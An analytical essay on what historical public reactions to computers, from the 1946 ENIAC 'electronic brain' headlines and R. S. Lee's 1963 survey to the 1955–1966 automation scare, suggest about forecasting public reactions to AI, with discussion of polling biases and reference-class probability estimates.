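# What earlier public reactions to computers predict about reactions to AI

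## How past reactions to computers can serve as forecasts

Electronic computers entered public life in February 1946, when the US War Department showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton calculating machine at the University of Pennsylvania. Since then Americans have heard several times that computers were about to think, take most jobs or run society, and each time newspapers, pollsters and governments recorded how people reacted. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 prompted similar predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Many commentators have replied that the public has been through this before. If they are right, how should public reactions to AI develop from here, and how could anyone check?

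Comparisons between reactions to AI and past reactions to computers were popular in the autumn of 2026. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, observed that low unemployment and fear of automation were again occurring together, and suggested that history might have a lesson for people who were worried. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called history a helpful guide. Earlier that year, a commentary in Fortune (2026) made a similar argument from a more recent case, search engines, which, as far as its author had heard, never caused massive job losses and instead created new kinds of work.

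These arguments tend to conflate a claim about machines (the feared harm did not come) with a claim about people (the fear went away). Either can be true without the other. Boran's (2026) column on the Irish site TechCentral, *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, lists genetically modified "Frankenfoods" among the overblown panics of the past, but also recalls that the word contributed to a decade of coinages and real trade disputes in the European Union. By this account, the food was harmless, but opposition to it still had consequences. People can also stop worrying about something that later hurts them. The record of public reactions is direct evidence only about the claim about people.

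Boran predicts that three decades from now the public's alarm will have subsided and some columnist will be looking back on a "Great AI Panic of the 2020s". This forecast is very easy to fulfil, because somebody will write that column in almost any future. A forecast that could fail needs a measure, a threshold and a date. One invented example is that fewer than 1% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in any month of 2031.

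### Three reactions and what would show them

Overattribution means crediting a machine with abilities or a mind that it does not have at the time. Showing it requires evidence of what people believed and what machines could do that year. The most useful evidence of belief comes from five survey statements that R. S. Lee used in 1963, which Martin (1995) reprints in *ENIAC*, a study of the machine's press coverage. Agreement with them indicates what researchers call the "awesome thinking machine" view, the belief that computers are autonomous things that think and outdo people. Three of the statements concern ability: that computers can think like a human being, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, and that there is no limit to what they can do. The other two, that the machines are strange and frightening and that they stagger the imagination, are poor evidence of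 overattribution because a person who understood the hardware exactly could agree with both. The ability statements are hard to compare over long periods because machines improve. An answer that was plainly wrong in 1963 may be defensible decades later, so equal percentages in two surveys need not mean that people were equally mistaken.

Backlash means organised or widely felt opposition to a technology, shown in polls, protests, votes, strikes or laws. Worry alone is not backlash, since many people are uneasy about a device and still use it every day. Polls are good evidence when they measure opposition to something specific, such as a building, a purchase or a use. Strikes and laws are stronger evidence in one way, because somebody has to give something up for them, but they also need interpretation. Workers may strike over how a machine is introduced without objecting to the machine itself,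 and a legislature may act for a small lobby while most voters have no view.

Complacency is a decline in public or official attention to a technology's risks while the technology continues to spread or improve. Showing it requires evidence of both trends, because if attention falls when the technology stalls, people are responding to events. The term as defined here doesn't imply blame, since the risk may not have been real, or attention may have fallen for a good reason, such as a new law that dealt with the worst of the problem. Good evidence would be answers to the same poll question over many years, or counts of articles and legislative hearings, compared with the number of machines in use.

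A cycle is one run from high expectations or alarm to disappointment or indifference. People who expect reactions to AI to repeat earlier reactions to computers may be making a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that people will overrate AI, turn against it without much lasting effect, and then lose interest while it spreads. Most commentators seem to mean the weak claim, which is only that the alarm will fade and is easier to test.

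### Reading old newspapers

A press archive shows what editors printed, and Martin's study illustrates how far that can be from showing what readers believed. Martin took 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines into nouns for what ENIAC was likened to, adjectives for its qualities, and verbs for its supposed actions. The clippings came from the court files of a lawsuit between the computer makers Sperry Rand and Honeywell, which included the personal papers of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors. Martin assumed that the clippings were representative of the coverage. They may be, but an inventor has little reason to keep short, dull items from the inside pages, and a collection of clippings leaves out the newspapers that ignored the story.

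Martin also assumed that headlines could stand in for full articles, reasoning that casual readers get their images of science from headlines. Headlines are reasonable evidence of which images were in circulation, but they are less useful for finding out what a careful reader could have learned, because some of the articles Martin quotes include cautions from the War Department or the inventors that don't appear in the headline.

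It is also unclear who read the articles. Before founding the Gallup poll, George Gallup made his reputation by going through newspapers page by page with readers to see what they had looked at. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) reports that they looked at comic strips, obituaries and features far more than editorials or international news. Martin, drawing on the communication researcher Joseph Klapper, argues that people who did read a story interpreted it through their own values, friends and experience, so the press was a contributing cause of public beliefs but not the primary one.

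Martin still concludes that the 1946 headlines shaped the public's idea of computers for decades, mainly because the images in the headlines match statements that people agreed with in surveys from 1963 onwards. This match is suggestive, but Martin cites no attitude survey from before 1963. In the 17 years between, Americans also saw films, advertisements and a growing number of working computers, any of which could have given them the same ideas.

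The amount of coverage may be a better guide to public alarm than its wording. Boran cites a 1999 paper in *Science* by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear. That finding came from the dispute over genetically modified food and may not apply to computers, but two people can at least count articles and get the same number.

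### Reading old polls

Polls measure belief more directly, but they start late and the early ones used unrepresentative samples. Gallup asked its first official question in September 1935. Until the 1950s American pollsters mostly used quotas, telling interviewers how many people of each kind to find and letting them choose whom to approach. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, 2011) compares a Gallup poll of December 1940 with that year's census. Women made up 33% of the sample but half of the adult population, African Americans 3% compared with 9%, and Southerners 12% compared with 25%. Gallup underrepresented these groups on purpose, to match the people who voted. Other distortions were accidental. Interviewers preferred safe streets and approachable people, so almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample that year had been to college, compared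 with about 11% of the public.

An early poll is a fair guide to whether opinion was changing, but a worse guide to how many people held a view. When Berinsky and colleagues reweighted the old polls to match the census, the share of Democrats rose by 4 points on average, while support for compulsory military service never changed by more than half a point. In both series, the corrected and uncorrected figures rose and fell together.

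The modern remedy is a probability sample, which is drawn at random from the whole population so that pollsters can estimate its error. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an online poll, open to anyone who signed up, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a probability sample the same question, 3% agreed.

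A good sample does not prevent wording effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is phrased. In Pew's 2026 survey on AI, 37% chose the middle option between concern and excitement, and many of them would have picked a side if there had been no middle option. Wording also changes over time. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and about AI in 2026, yet it reports the two as one trend, as Roser points out.

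The drift gets much worse over sixty years. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of American concern about AI, compares a 1965 question from the pollster Louis Harris about whether people felt threatened by automation at their own work with a recent Quinnipiac University question about whether AI will reduce job opportunities in general. People answer these two questions very differently even on the same day. This is the general-personal gap, the difference between the share who expect a technology to hurt others and the share who expect it to hurt them. For example, about 70% of Americans expect AI to make work harder to find, while nearly a third fear for their own jobs, according to *The Economist*'s leader *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Marist's comparison could therefore show a steep rise in fear even if nobody had changed their mind.

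Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, one survey found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI among Americans' concerns, while another found 72% against an AI data centre in their own community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The same voter can oppose a local data centre and still worry more about living costs. Salience is usually measured with an open question that Gallup (2026) still asks: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, which could remind them of issues they had forgotten. Salience is the key measure of complacency, because people may go on disliking a technology for decades after they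 have stopped thinking about it. A forecast that "alarm will fade" can therefore be right about salience but wrong about whether people still dislike the technology.

There is very little polling about computers from before the 1960s. Igo shows that pollsters made their living by selling results to newspapers, broadcasters and companies. They asked about what was in the news, and Gallup's review of its own questions covers wartime rationing in the 1940s, the Korean War in the 1950s and civil rights in the 1960s. We should therefore expect questions about computers to cluster in the years of alarm and then stop. This makes it harder to study how alarm ends, because a gap in the polling may mean that the public lost interest or only that pollsters did.

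### From a few cases to a probability

Reference-class forecasting starts from what happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and then looks at the details of the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it to correct overconfident plans. It works well for forecasts such as the cost of a new railway, because a forecaster can look up hundreds of finished projects, but there are only a handful of past cases of public reactions to computers.

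An example with invented counts shows how well a handful of past cases can support a forecast. Suppose that alarm about computers faded in 4 of 4 past cycles, and let *p* be the chance that it fades in any one cycle. We assume that, before looking at the record, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* fadings in *n* cycles, the best estimate for the next cycle is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), here 5/6 or 83%. If alarm faded in every past cycle, the probability that *p* is below some value *x* is *x* raised to the power *n* + 1. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives *x* = 0.05^(1/5), about 0.55, so there is still a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is under 55%.

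| Invented record | Estimate that alarm fades next time | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 cycles | 83% | 55% |
| 3 of 4 cycles | 67% | 34% |
| 2 of 2 cycles | 75% | 37% |
| 20 of 20 cycles | 95% | 87% |

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but successive American computer scares shared newspapers, companies and trade unions, and people in the later ones remembered the earlier ones. If four cycles carry only as much information as two independent ones, the row for two cycles applies, and the estimate drops to 75% and the lower bound to 37%. Recoding a single ambiguous case has a similar effect. The estimate also depends on the prior. With no cases, the formula gives 50%, and another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which favours extreme values of *p*, gives 90% for the same 4 of 4. With so few cases, "it has always faded before" supports only moderate confidence that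 it will fade again.

Choosing the cases is harder than doing the arithmetic. Boran's examples include self-replicating "grey goo" and the "bicycle face" that Victorians thought cycling would give women. People remember these as panics because the fears passed, so a set of remembered panics will nearly always show fear fading. The honest method is to set the rule for inclusion before looking up how the cases ended. Including other technologies, such as nuclear power, would add cases, but each would resemble AI less.

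The formula also depends on AI belonging in the class. Boran concedes that AI may differ in one way, because the loudest alarms now come from the people building it, though the same column quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing saying that we should expect machines to take control. Such a difference matters if it bears on why alarm faded before. If alarm faded because the machines failed to do what people feared, the record is informative mainly about a future in which AI also falls short. If it faded because people tire of any subject, as some formal models of attention and hype assume, the record should apply to AI much better. Distinguishing these explanations requires the details of each case, not just a count of how the cases ended.

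The cases since 1946 fall into five overlapping periods, best documented in the United States, with some evidence from Canada, Britain and Australia. They are the arrival of the "electronic brain" (1946–1963), the automation scare (1955–1966), the dispute over data banks and privacy (1965–1980), the promises and funding cuts of AI research (1958–1993), and the spread of microchips, home computers and robots (1978–2021). The reaction to AI from 2022 to December 2026 is the new case to compare with them.

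## The electronic brain in the press and in public belief, 1946–1963

The US War Department showed ENIAC to reporters at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School on Thursday, 14 February 1946. Leading builders of calculating machines, including Vannevar Bush at MIT and Howard Aiken at Harvard, had thought the project a waste of government money, and ENIAC's engineers wanted funds for a successor, EDVAC. Martin, who mistakenly puts the event on a Saturday, describes the press conference as a way to answer the critics and win over taxpayers.

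The mathematician Arthur Burks, who ran the demonstration, announced that he was going to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. He recalled that ENIAC finished one second later, before the reporters looked up. He then had it compute the path of an artillery shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. People working with desk calculators needed three days for this, and the best earlier machine needed half an hour. ENIAC took 20 seconds, less time than the shell would spend in the air. These results were real, but the reporters saw only the button and the answer, not the work of planning the arithmetic in advance and setting the machine's 6,000 switches.

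The next day's *New York World-Telegram* called ENIAC a "Magic Brain". The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* said it thought faster than Einstein, and the *New York Post* joked that the machine wouldn't look after the baby "yet". Martin found that headlines repeatedly used the nouns brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. They described the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious, and their verbs credited it with actions such as thinking. The photographs had a similar effect. Newspapers passed over a group portrait of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of a huge room of wires and lights, in which the people looked small and seemed to be serving the machine.

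Martin does not say how often each image recurred, but she prints 26 headlines dated 15 February. Fifteen of them call ENIAC a brain, a robot, an Einstein or a "mental giant". Most of the other 11 describe a very fast calculator, as in the *New York Times*'s "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Seven of the 15 put the word in quotation marks, which suggests that some editors meant it as a figure of speech. Martin also lists the *Baltimore Sun*'s "'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" under images of a brain, although the brain in that phrase is the inventor's. She chose these headlines as illustrations, so the true proportion may have been different, but even her selection is less uniform than her conclusions suggest.

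### The corrections

ENIAC's makers objected to the comparison with a brain from the first day. In the *New York Journal-American*, a story about the Army's "Robot Brain" included a War Department caution that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking, and that minds like Einstein's still had to formulate the problems. John Mauchly, ENIAC's co-inventor, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same. When a high school student wrote to him that October about solving an algebra problem by computer, he replied that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, not algebra. He said that somebody had to decide which arithmetic it should do, so the country would need more students with good training in mathematics as machines became bigger and faster.

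In Britain the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, described it in *Nature* in October 1946 under a plain title. The London *Times* reported on his article on 1 November and called the machine "An Electronic Brain". Hartree immediately wrote to complain, and the next week the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. That same week the British government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced a new computer, the ACE, in a press release whose title included the words "New Automatic Brain". American newspapers then reported that the British were building a robot that would out-think the American one.

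Alan Turing, who had conceived the ACE, told a reporter that no machine could be a complete substitute for the human brain, and that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". The article ran under the headline "'Brain' Machine Makes Slowpoke of Man".

Martin finds that these corrections changed very little and that exaggerated images continued into the early 1960s. The vocabulary also lasted. Halacy (1962) gave *Computers*, a popular introduction, the careful subtitle "the machines we think with" but still called a chapter "The Electronic Brain".

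### Where else the image came from

The British press release shows that people other than journalists also used the word. Early researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) also viewed the modern computer as a thinking machine, according to a column on the origins of AI in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021) traces the same idea from the 1950s to the early 1970s in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, magazines that many scientists and engineers read.

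The first book on electronic computers for a broad audience was Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, published in 1949. Berkeley had helped to found the main American society for computing. He meant the title seriously, and spent his first chapter on whether a machine can think. *We Have Never Been Digital*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that he also looked forward to self-steering lawnmowers, automatic translation and a cooking machine controlled by tape, and asked what he should do when a robot made his own skills worthless. The book's title may count as overattribution, because it referred to existing machines, but these predictions do not, because they described machines that had not been built yet.

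*Time* magazine put Harvard's Mark III computer on its cover in 1950. Its next cover story on computers came in 1965, according to TIME's *The Computer in Society* (2013), so for most of this period computers made the news only occasionally, as wonders.

Television probably strengthened the public's belief in the electronic brain. On election night in November 1952, CBS used UNIVAC, a commercial computer built by Remington Rand, to forecast the presidential race. Opinion polls had pointed to a close contest. From a small part of the vote, UNIVAC projected a landslide of 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower. The people running it didn't believe the figure, and CBS didn't broadcast it. Eisenhower won 442, and later that night a Remington Rand representative admitted on air that the first forecast had been right. Viewers could reasonably conclude that a computer had predicted the result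 better than the experts. They could much less easily tell from the broadcast that a statistician had helped devise the forecasting method and that UNIVAC had only carried it out.

### What the makers told the public

Computer companies worried about the brain image early. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, insisted on calling one of its first machines a "calculator" because "computer" had always meant a person, and he feared the word would make people think of unemployment. Mangrum (2025), in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, takes this story from the historians Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray and discusses it alongside *The Desk Set*, a 1955 Broadway comedy. In the play, four women in a broadcasting company's research department learn that an engineer is about to install an "electronic brain" called Emmarac and assume it will replace them.

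The historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about computers from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, since it has an electronic brain for that. *Attack of the Giant Brains*, Penn State's account of Yood's research, describes how the industry responded with a full public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs.

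The reassuring message was that a computer is an obedient tool. Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, gave *Fortune* magazine a version of it. He had programmed a computer to learn checkers so well that it consistently beat him. But according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he insisted that a machine could do nothing until somebody had shown it how to proceed, and that it would never have a will of its own.

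But the same companies also promoted computers as marvels. Martin recounts that Watson had the Mark I, an earlier Harvard machine built by IBM, put in a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make it look futuristic. At a computer conference in 1961, the president of Remington Rand repeated the saying that one top American physicist with a large computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. An audience that heard both messages would have thought computers enormously useful and slightly uncanny, which is close to what the first national survey found.

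### Lee's survey of 1963

The best evidence of what Americans believed about computers comes from Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes to technology as a consultant to IBM. In May 1963 interviewers questioned 3,000 people in person, a cross-section of the American public that Lee described as scientifically selected. He and his colleagues had first done extensive exploratory work so that the questions would cover the full variety of opinion. He presented the figures at two academic conferences in 1964 and summarised the findings for computer professionals in December 1966, in Datamation's *the social implications of information processing*.

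Few of the people interviewed had seen a computer. They knew about computers from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts, yet they were fascinated, and often used words like "amazing" and "astounding". They also understood more than one might expect from the headlines of 1946. Most saw the computer as a general-purpose problem-solving device, useful in business offices, scientific research, space flight and defence, and no single use dominated their thinking.

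Lee found two views of the computer. The dominant one was that it is a beneficial tool. This view was strongest among people who knew the business world, were interested in mechanical things, were optimistic or were open to new things. Young, college-educated people were the keenest to learn more.

The second current, which Lee described as an undercurrent of uneasiness, came from the belief that the computer is an autonomous thinking machine. The five statements introduced earlier, such as "there is no limit to what these machines can do", measured this "awesome thinking machine" view. Lee linked it to the misconceptions that computers could solve any problem, always gave the right answer, and thought as humans do. People also had little idea, Lee wrote, that someone had to analyse the problem and write a program before the machine could do anything.

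Lee's analysis showed that uneasiness about computers centred on the idea that a machine could think, rather than on automation or lost jobs. People had considered thinking unique to the human mind, and the idea that a machine could do it made them feel inferior. Lee compared this to the blows that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had dealt to human self-importance.

Lee chose to describe these results without percentages, and Martin reprints the five statements without the share of people who agreed with each. The terms "dominant" and "undercurrent" indicate which view was more common, but not by how much. The "undercurrent" could have been the view of 15% of the public or 45%, which are very different baselines for measuring any later change.

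By the standards of 1963, these people were mistaken on most of the ability statements. Burck's survey of the field a year later found computers that played excellent checkers and proved some theorems in logic, but no chess program much better than an advanced novice and little progress in getting machines to form concepts. People who agreed that computers think like human beings, or that they have no limits, credited them with abilities they lacked. It is more defensible to agree that computers "sort of make you feel" that machines can be smarter than people, particularly for anyone who remembered the 1952 election or had lost to Samuel's program.

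### Why the two views could coexist

Lee called the two currents "completely independent". In statistical terms, knowing how strongly someone saw the computer as a beneficial tool gave no help in guessing whether they also saw it as an awesome thinking machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people hold the first view and 40% hold the second. If the views are independent, the public divides like this:

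| Invented example | Sees a thinking machine | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a beneficial tool | 28% | 42% |
| Does not | 12% | 18% |

Among admirers, the people who think that computers do a lot of good, two in five (28 out of 70) see a thinking machine, the same share as among everyone else (12 out of 30). Most of the people who hold this unsettling belief (28 out of 40) are therefore admirers. If admiration and unease were opposite ends of one scale, almost no admirers would hold the belief.

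A campaign that persuades people that computers are useful may not reduce their unease, because that unease doesn't come from doubts about usefulness. A single poll question about whether people are for or against computers would also miss much of what they think, since someone who finds computers both useful and unsettling has to choose one side or the middle. A pollster who switched from asking about benefits to asking about fears could report a turn against computers when nobody had changed their mind.

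Later writers have sometimes missed this point. The summary of *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study from the early 1980s, describes North Americans as seeing computers as "either" beneficial tools "or" awesome thinking machines, and dates the original study to 1970. Other samples give some support for treating the two attitudes as separate. Noble and O'Connor describe a 1982 survey of professionals in Baltimore that found one group of attitudes very like Lee's "beneficial tool" and a separate one about computers being cold and dehumanising.

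The finding may be flawed, though, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Agreeing with any of the five "awesome thinking machine" statements counted as awe, and if agreeing with the "beneficial tool" statements likewise counted as admiration, these people would have scored high on both. That could hide a real tendency for admirers to be less afraid. Even so, it would take a lot of automatic agreement to produce the whole pattern, and it seems safe to conclude that many people both admired computers and found them unsettling.

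Lee's evidence on familiarity is also useful for forecasting. Among educated people without technical training, unease was highest in those most remote from computers, lower in those who came across them through work or acquaintances, and almost absent in those who had direct contact with them. Lee also cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT and seen hardly any anxiety or tendency to treat the machine as a person. Neisser inferred that the public's unease would pass.

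This may be partly a selection effect, because people who find computers disturbing are less likely to take jobs near them. Lee's own reservation was that the pattern might not hold once large numbers of non-technical people used programs that could adapt and hold a conversation. Chatbots fit that description, so the earliest evidence that people will get used to computers may not apply to them.

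### Did the headlines cause the beliefs?

Martin argues that the press created the "awesome thinking machine" view, and that the inflated expectations then led to disillusionment and distrust. The first claim is hard to prove because no survey predates the coverage, but Lee's results bear on it indirectly.

Some of the 1963 findings fit Martin's account well. Besides agreeing with the five statements, people believed that computers always gave the right answer, much as the headlines had portrayed them. Most people still relied on the media for what they knew about computers, and those with the least direct experience were the most uneasy. Martin, drawing on the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, argues that the press has the most influence on subjects where readers have no other source of information.

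Other results fit Martin's account less well. The newspapers that called ENIAC a brain also promised better weather forecasts and faster engineering, often in the same article. If newspapers had been the main source of both views, people who read more news should have held both more strongly, so the two scores should have risen together. Lee found that they didn't. But education could have masked the link if educated people read more news and were less prone to awe, so this is only moderate evidence against Martin.

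The fear is also older than the press coverage. Burck traced it to the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. When the *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein" in February 1946, it relied on readers already knowing the story. Scientists and manufacturers were also supplying the image, so newspapers probably spread and sustained an idea that would have existed in some form anyway. How much difference they made is unknown. A poll in 1946 could have helped show this by comparing New Yorkers who read the *Times*, which used "Electronic Computer", with those who read the *Herald Tribune*, which used "Electronic 'Brain'", but Martin cites no such comparison.

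She does cite surveys from 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which people still agreed with statements like Lee's. The surveys used different samples, one of them Australian, so they show that the belief persisted but not whether it became more or less common.

The case for disillusionment is weaker. Martin relies mainly on newspaper articles marking ENIAC's anniversaries, above all one from the *New York Times* in 1971 headed "Computer is 25 and Its Users are Critical". The complaints she quotes from it concern business applications, and businesses had separate reasons to be disappointed. In 1953, before any American company had applied a computer to administrative work, a systems specialist named W. B. Worthington was already telling colleagues that the first firm in each industry to "operate in milliseconds" would far outperform its competitors. Hundreds of companies bought computers before anyone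 had shown that they would be profitable. According to Communications of the ACM, the results were almost always disappointing, because the machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than expected. Yood told Penn State that by the late 1950s it was "abundantly clear" that the gains promised by salesmen had not arrived. These buyers were disappointed because of sales pitches made in the 1950s, and it is hard to see how the headlines of 1946 contributed.

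In May 1963, several years after offices had become disappointed with computers, Lee found that the wider public was still mostly excited about them. The public did not share the offices' disappointment because most people had never bought or used a computer.

Disappointment and unease did not stop computers from spreading. Martin counts two electronic computers in the world in 1946 and more than 200 a decade later, and Remington Rand's president put the number at over 5,000 in 1961. Yood considers the "giant brain" image perhaps the biggest reason that computers were slow to reach their potential in business, but his other reasons, such as limited hardware and senior managers who wouldn't hand over their data, seem enough to explain the delay. Martin suggests that the image may have held back acceptance of computers at work, but also that excitement about ENIAC helped computers spread. Both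 could be true, but almost any sales figures would fit the two claims together.

By 1964 commentators and the public also had different worries about computers. Burck distinguished the fear that computers would make people feel inferior from the fear of mass unemployment, and wrote that the second worried "the columnists and commentators". Lee had found in interviews that the public's unease was mostly of the first kind. Part of the difference may be due to wording, since people asked about "computers" may not have been thinking of automated factories. But anyone who judged the public mood from opinion columns in those years would have expected people to fear for their jobs, and would have missed their unease about the machine itself.

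## The automation scare, 1955–1966

The columnists who feared for jobs called the danger "automation", a word that standard dictionaries did not yet list in 1955. Engineers in the Detroit car industry used it to mean equipment that moved parts from one machine to the next without manual handling. The consultant John Diebold, in a 1952 book, used it to mean redesigning a whole factory around automatic control. Many other people took it to mean a factory with no workers.

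In a speech in February 1955, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, cited a poll of more than a thousand factory workers. Among those with an opinion, about 75% favoured more "new and improved machines", but only 40% favoured more "automation". In *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), the version of the speech printed by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Fairless blamed propaganda for the difference because he considered the two things identical. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the workers may have heard a real difference between a machine that helps its operator and one that doesn't need an operator.

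Congress held its first hearings on automation that October. A subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman of Texas sat for nine days and heard more than twenty witnesses, including company presidents, union leaders and engineers. *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955) reports that "not a single witness" opposed automation. The subcommittee agreed with the unions that displaced workers might need retraining, severance pay or help with moving. It expected automation to directly affect only a small fraction of the labour force, but warned that a significant recession could make the adjustment much more painful.

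### Two recessions

Recessions followed in 1957–58 and from April 1960 to February 1961. Unemployment had averaged 4.3% of the labour force in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these annual averages for the next twelve years:

| 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

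After the Korean War, each recovery left more people out of work than the one before, so it was reasonable to suspect a lasting cause. In *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a retrospective for the *Detroit Free Press*, Robinson (1965) recalled forecasts from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10% in 1965.

By February 1961, when 5.4 million Americans were out of work, some officials were blaming automation. Time's *The Automation Jobless* reported that Illinois's labor director blamed it for the unemployment of most of the state's 315,000 jobless. Russell Ackoff, an expert on business problems at the Case Institute, called automation the country's second most important problem, after peace. Congressman Elmer Holland worried most about "the worker who is not hired", because a company can shrink its workforce without laying anyone off.

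*Time* reported that chemical companies had raised output by 27% since 1956 with 3% fewer production jobs, and that 50 people at the Census Bureau had done tabulations that took 4,100 in 1950. Its figures for car workers were less persuasive. Their number fell from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000 in November 1960, but 1955 was a record year for car production and 1960 ended in a recession. *Time* conceded that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession. Tom Kleene reported, in an article printed beside Robinson's, that by 1964 General Motors employed about 500,000 people, only 4,000 fewer than in 1955.

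John Snyder, the president of U.S. Industries, which made automated machinery, gave one of the most widely quoted numbers when he said that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week. People who build the machines were therefore raising alarm about them before AI. Robinson wrote that Snyder had no reliable figures to support his number, but it matches a simple calculation by Ben Seligman, the research director of a retail workers' union, in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. Output per hour had been rising by 3.6% a year since 1960, and the private labour force was 60 million. If total output stayed the same, employers would need about 2.1 million fewer workers each year, or 40,000 a week. Young people starting work would need another 1.5 million jobs a year.

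This is a fair estimate of how many jobs economic growth had to supply, but not of how many people machines put out of work, because output did not stay the same. The sociologist Daniel Bell told Robinson, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it." Robinson reported that employers were creating 2.5 to 3.5 million jobs a year. He also reported that Labor Department economists put the average loss in manufacturing during the 1950s at only 187,000 jobs a year.

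People wrote a lot about automation despite the shortage of good figures. A bibliography from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1962) listed more than 500 books, articles and speeches on the subject, most of them published since 1956.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The boldest statement of the alarm came in March 1964, when 35 people calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter. They included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", but the letter was mainly about cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

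Akst's *Automation Anxiety* and *The American Interest* both quote the core of the committee's argument. It said that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Since most families got their income from a job, the link between producing goods and being able to buy them was breaking. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not its members worked. As evidence, it cited three years in which productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year while unemployment stayed high, and it expected productivity to grow even faster "from now on".

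The forecast was based on only three years, during a recovery from a recession, when companies can raise output quickly by making fuller use of the people and equipment they already have. The argument also assumed that people would run out of things to buy. Heilbroner defended this assumption in a dispute with the economist Herbert Simon, who expected average family income to reach $28,000 (in 1966 dollars) after 2000. Heilbroner thought demand would stop growing long before incomes had doubled a few more times. Simon replied that he had "great respect" for people's ability to find reasonable ways to spend money.

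People can overrate computers without fearing for jobs, as Simon did. He predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, yet he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from poverty and nuclear weapons.

The press publicised the memorandum but treated it with little respect. Life magazine called the signatories "far-out thinkers", and Burck listed them among "offbeat groups". The government's inquiry into automation was proposed before the memorandum was issued, so the memorandum did not prompt it. Senator Jacob Javits had proposed a presidential commission in July 1963. Johnson (1964) asked Congress for one on 9 March in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, and the memorandum is dated 22 March.

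| Who and when | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener, mathematician, 1950 | Unemployment that would make the 1930s depression seem "a pleasant joke" | The highest annual rate before 1970 was 6.8%, in 1958 |
| Forecasters, 1957–58 | 10% unemployment in 1965 | 4.5% |
| John Snyder, early 1960s | Machines replace 40,000 workers a week | Manufacturing added over a million production workers in the three years to early 1965 |
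| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Productivity growth above 3.5% a year from then on | Growth slowed, especially after 1973 |
| Robert Heilbroner, 1965 | Machines gradually make human labour redundant | He gave no date, so the forecast cannot fail |

### What people feared for themselves

In a 1965 Louis Harris poll, only 8% of Americans said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four said it would make no difference, according to Marist Poll. The historian McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that an "automation panic" gripped both the press and the American public in the mid-1960s. There is good evidence of a panic in the press, but the poll is the most direct evidence of public feeling, and it is evidence against a panic there.

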